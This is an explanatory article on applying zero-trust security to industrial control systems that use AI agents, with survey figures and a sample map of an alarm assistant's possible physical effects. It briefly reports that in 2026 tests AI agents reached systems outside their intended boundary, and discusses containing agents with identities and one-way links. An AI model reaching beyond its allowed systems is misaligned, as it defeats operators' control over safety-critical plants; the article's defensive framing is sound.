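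Zero trust is a security approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network. On 8 October 2026, the NSA published a guide to applying it to operational technology, mainly for military networks, other national security systems and defence contractors. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the approach requires continuous verification of users, devices, workflows and communications. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA also warned that adding AI to operational technology introduces new risks and points of attack.

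For an AI agent, this would mean giving it its own identity and checking its permission each time it asks to read or change something. CISA's December 2025 guidance similarly asks operators to log the AI under an identity distinct from any ordinary user or machine. The checks would stop an agent from using a technician's account to reach the trip, but they would not stop a harmful request that the agent has permission to make, such as a badly timed work order.

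According to CISA's zero-trust guide, many industrial devices keep few logs, and some can't be routinely tested for security without the risk of stopping the process. An operator may therefore have to place the checks around an old safety controller instead of inside it, and show that no path bypasses them.

During tests in 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the boundary their developers had intended. A plant that connects an agent to its network should therefore test the boundary against the agent as well as against outsiders. A one-way link that physically cannot carry data back is easier to defend in a safety case than a firewall rule, because the argument does not depend on what the agent might try.

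### How far operators have traced the effects

The available figures on industry practice come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Nozomi Networks (2026) announced the results of a Takepoint Research survey sponsored by two security vendors, Nozomi itself and BlastWave, and by the trade publication Industrial Cyber. Only 11.9% of respondents had a formal, reviewed map of the AI decisions that could directly disrupt operations or affect the physical process or its safety systems. Just over a third had controls to protect their AI from manipulation, and 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

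The survey asked about AI for cybersecurity, not AI for running the process, and the announcement does not give the number of respondents. A low figure for mapping is also less alarming if many respondents have little AI to map. Although 87.7% were using, testing, evaluating or planning to use it, only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions, and 5.0% had agents in production. A security tool can still have physical effects. If it mistakes a controller's normal traffic for an attack and cuts the connection, operators may be unable to monitor part of the plant.

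A map does not have to be elaborate. For the alarm assistant on C-1, it might begin like this:

| What the assistant produces | Who acts on it | Possible physical effect | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong cause for a pressure alarm | Control-room operator | Steam stays on, and the trip has to act more often | Trip and relief valves |
| A recommendation to bypass the trip | Operator and shift supervisor | No automatic steam cut-off for some hours | Relief valves |
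| A proposal to lower an alarm's priority | Alarm engineer | Operators notice later upsets too late | Trip and relief valves |
| A summary that leaves out a failed valve test | Maintenance planner | A relief valve stays faulty for months | The trip, for upsets it can stop |

Only the first row would appear in a test of alarm advice. The last is the hardest to trace, because months can pass between the summary and the day the column needs the valve. Lee warns that many operators already lack the data to explain what went wrong after an incident. To investigate an incident like the one in the last row, they would need the summary, the records the assistant had read, the model version and the planner's decision. The site has to start keeping all four when it installs the assistant.
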